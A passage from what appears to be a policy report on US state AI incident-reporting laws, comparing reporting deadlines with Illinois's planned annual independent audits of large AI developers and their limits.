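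Neither law would necessarily have helped Australia. Companies report to state authorities, which don't have to tell foreign governments, and the reporting deadline can't start running until the company knows about the incident. California also defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a data breach with minor effects may not count. Winter and Bullock would have the federal government receive detailed reports, because most states lack the staff to handle them securely and use them. Until Congress acts, the state laws are the main American substitute for federal reporting.

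Illinois will instead require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, under a law signed in July 2026. This is the first state requirement of its kind, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A reporting deadline works only if a company notices an incident and classifies it correctly, whereas an auditor can look for incidents the company missed or left out. But annual audits are too infrequent to replace prompt reports. If the British trend continued, the tasks that agents can complete would become more than five times as long between one audit and the next.
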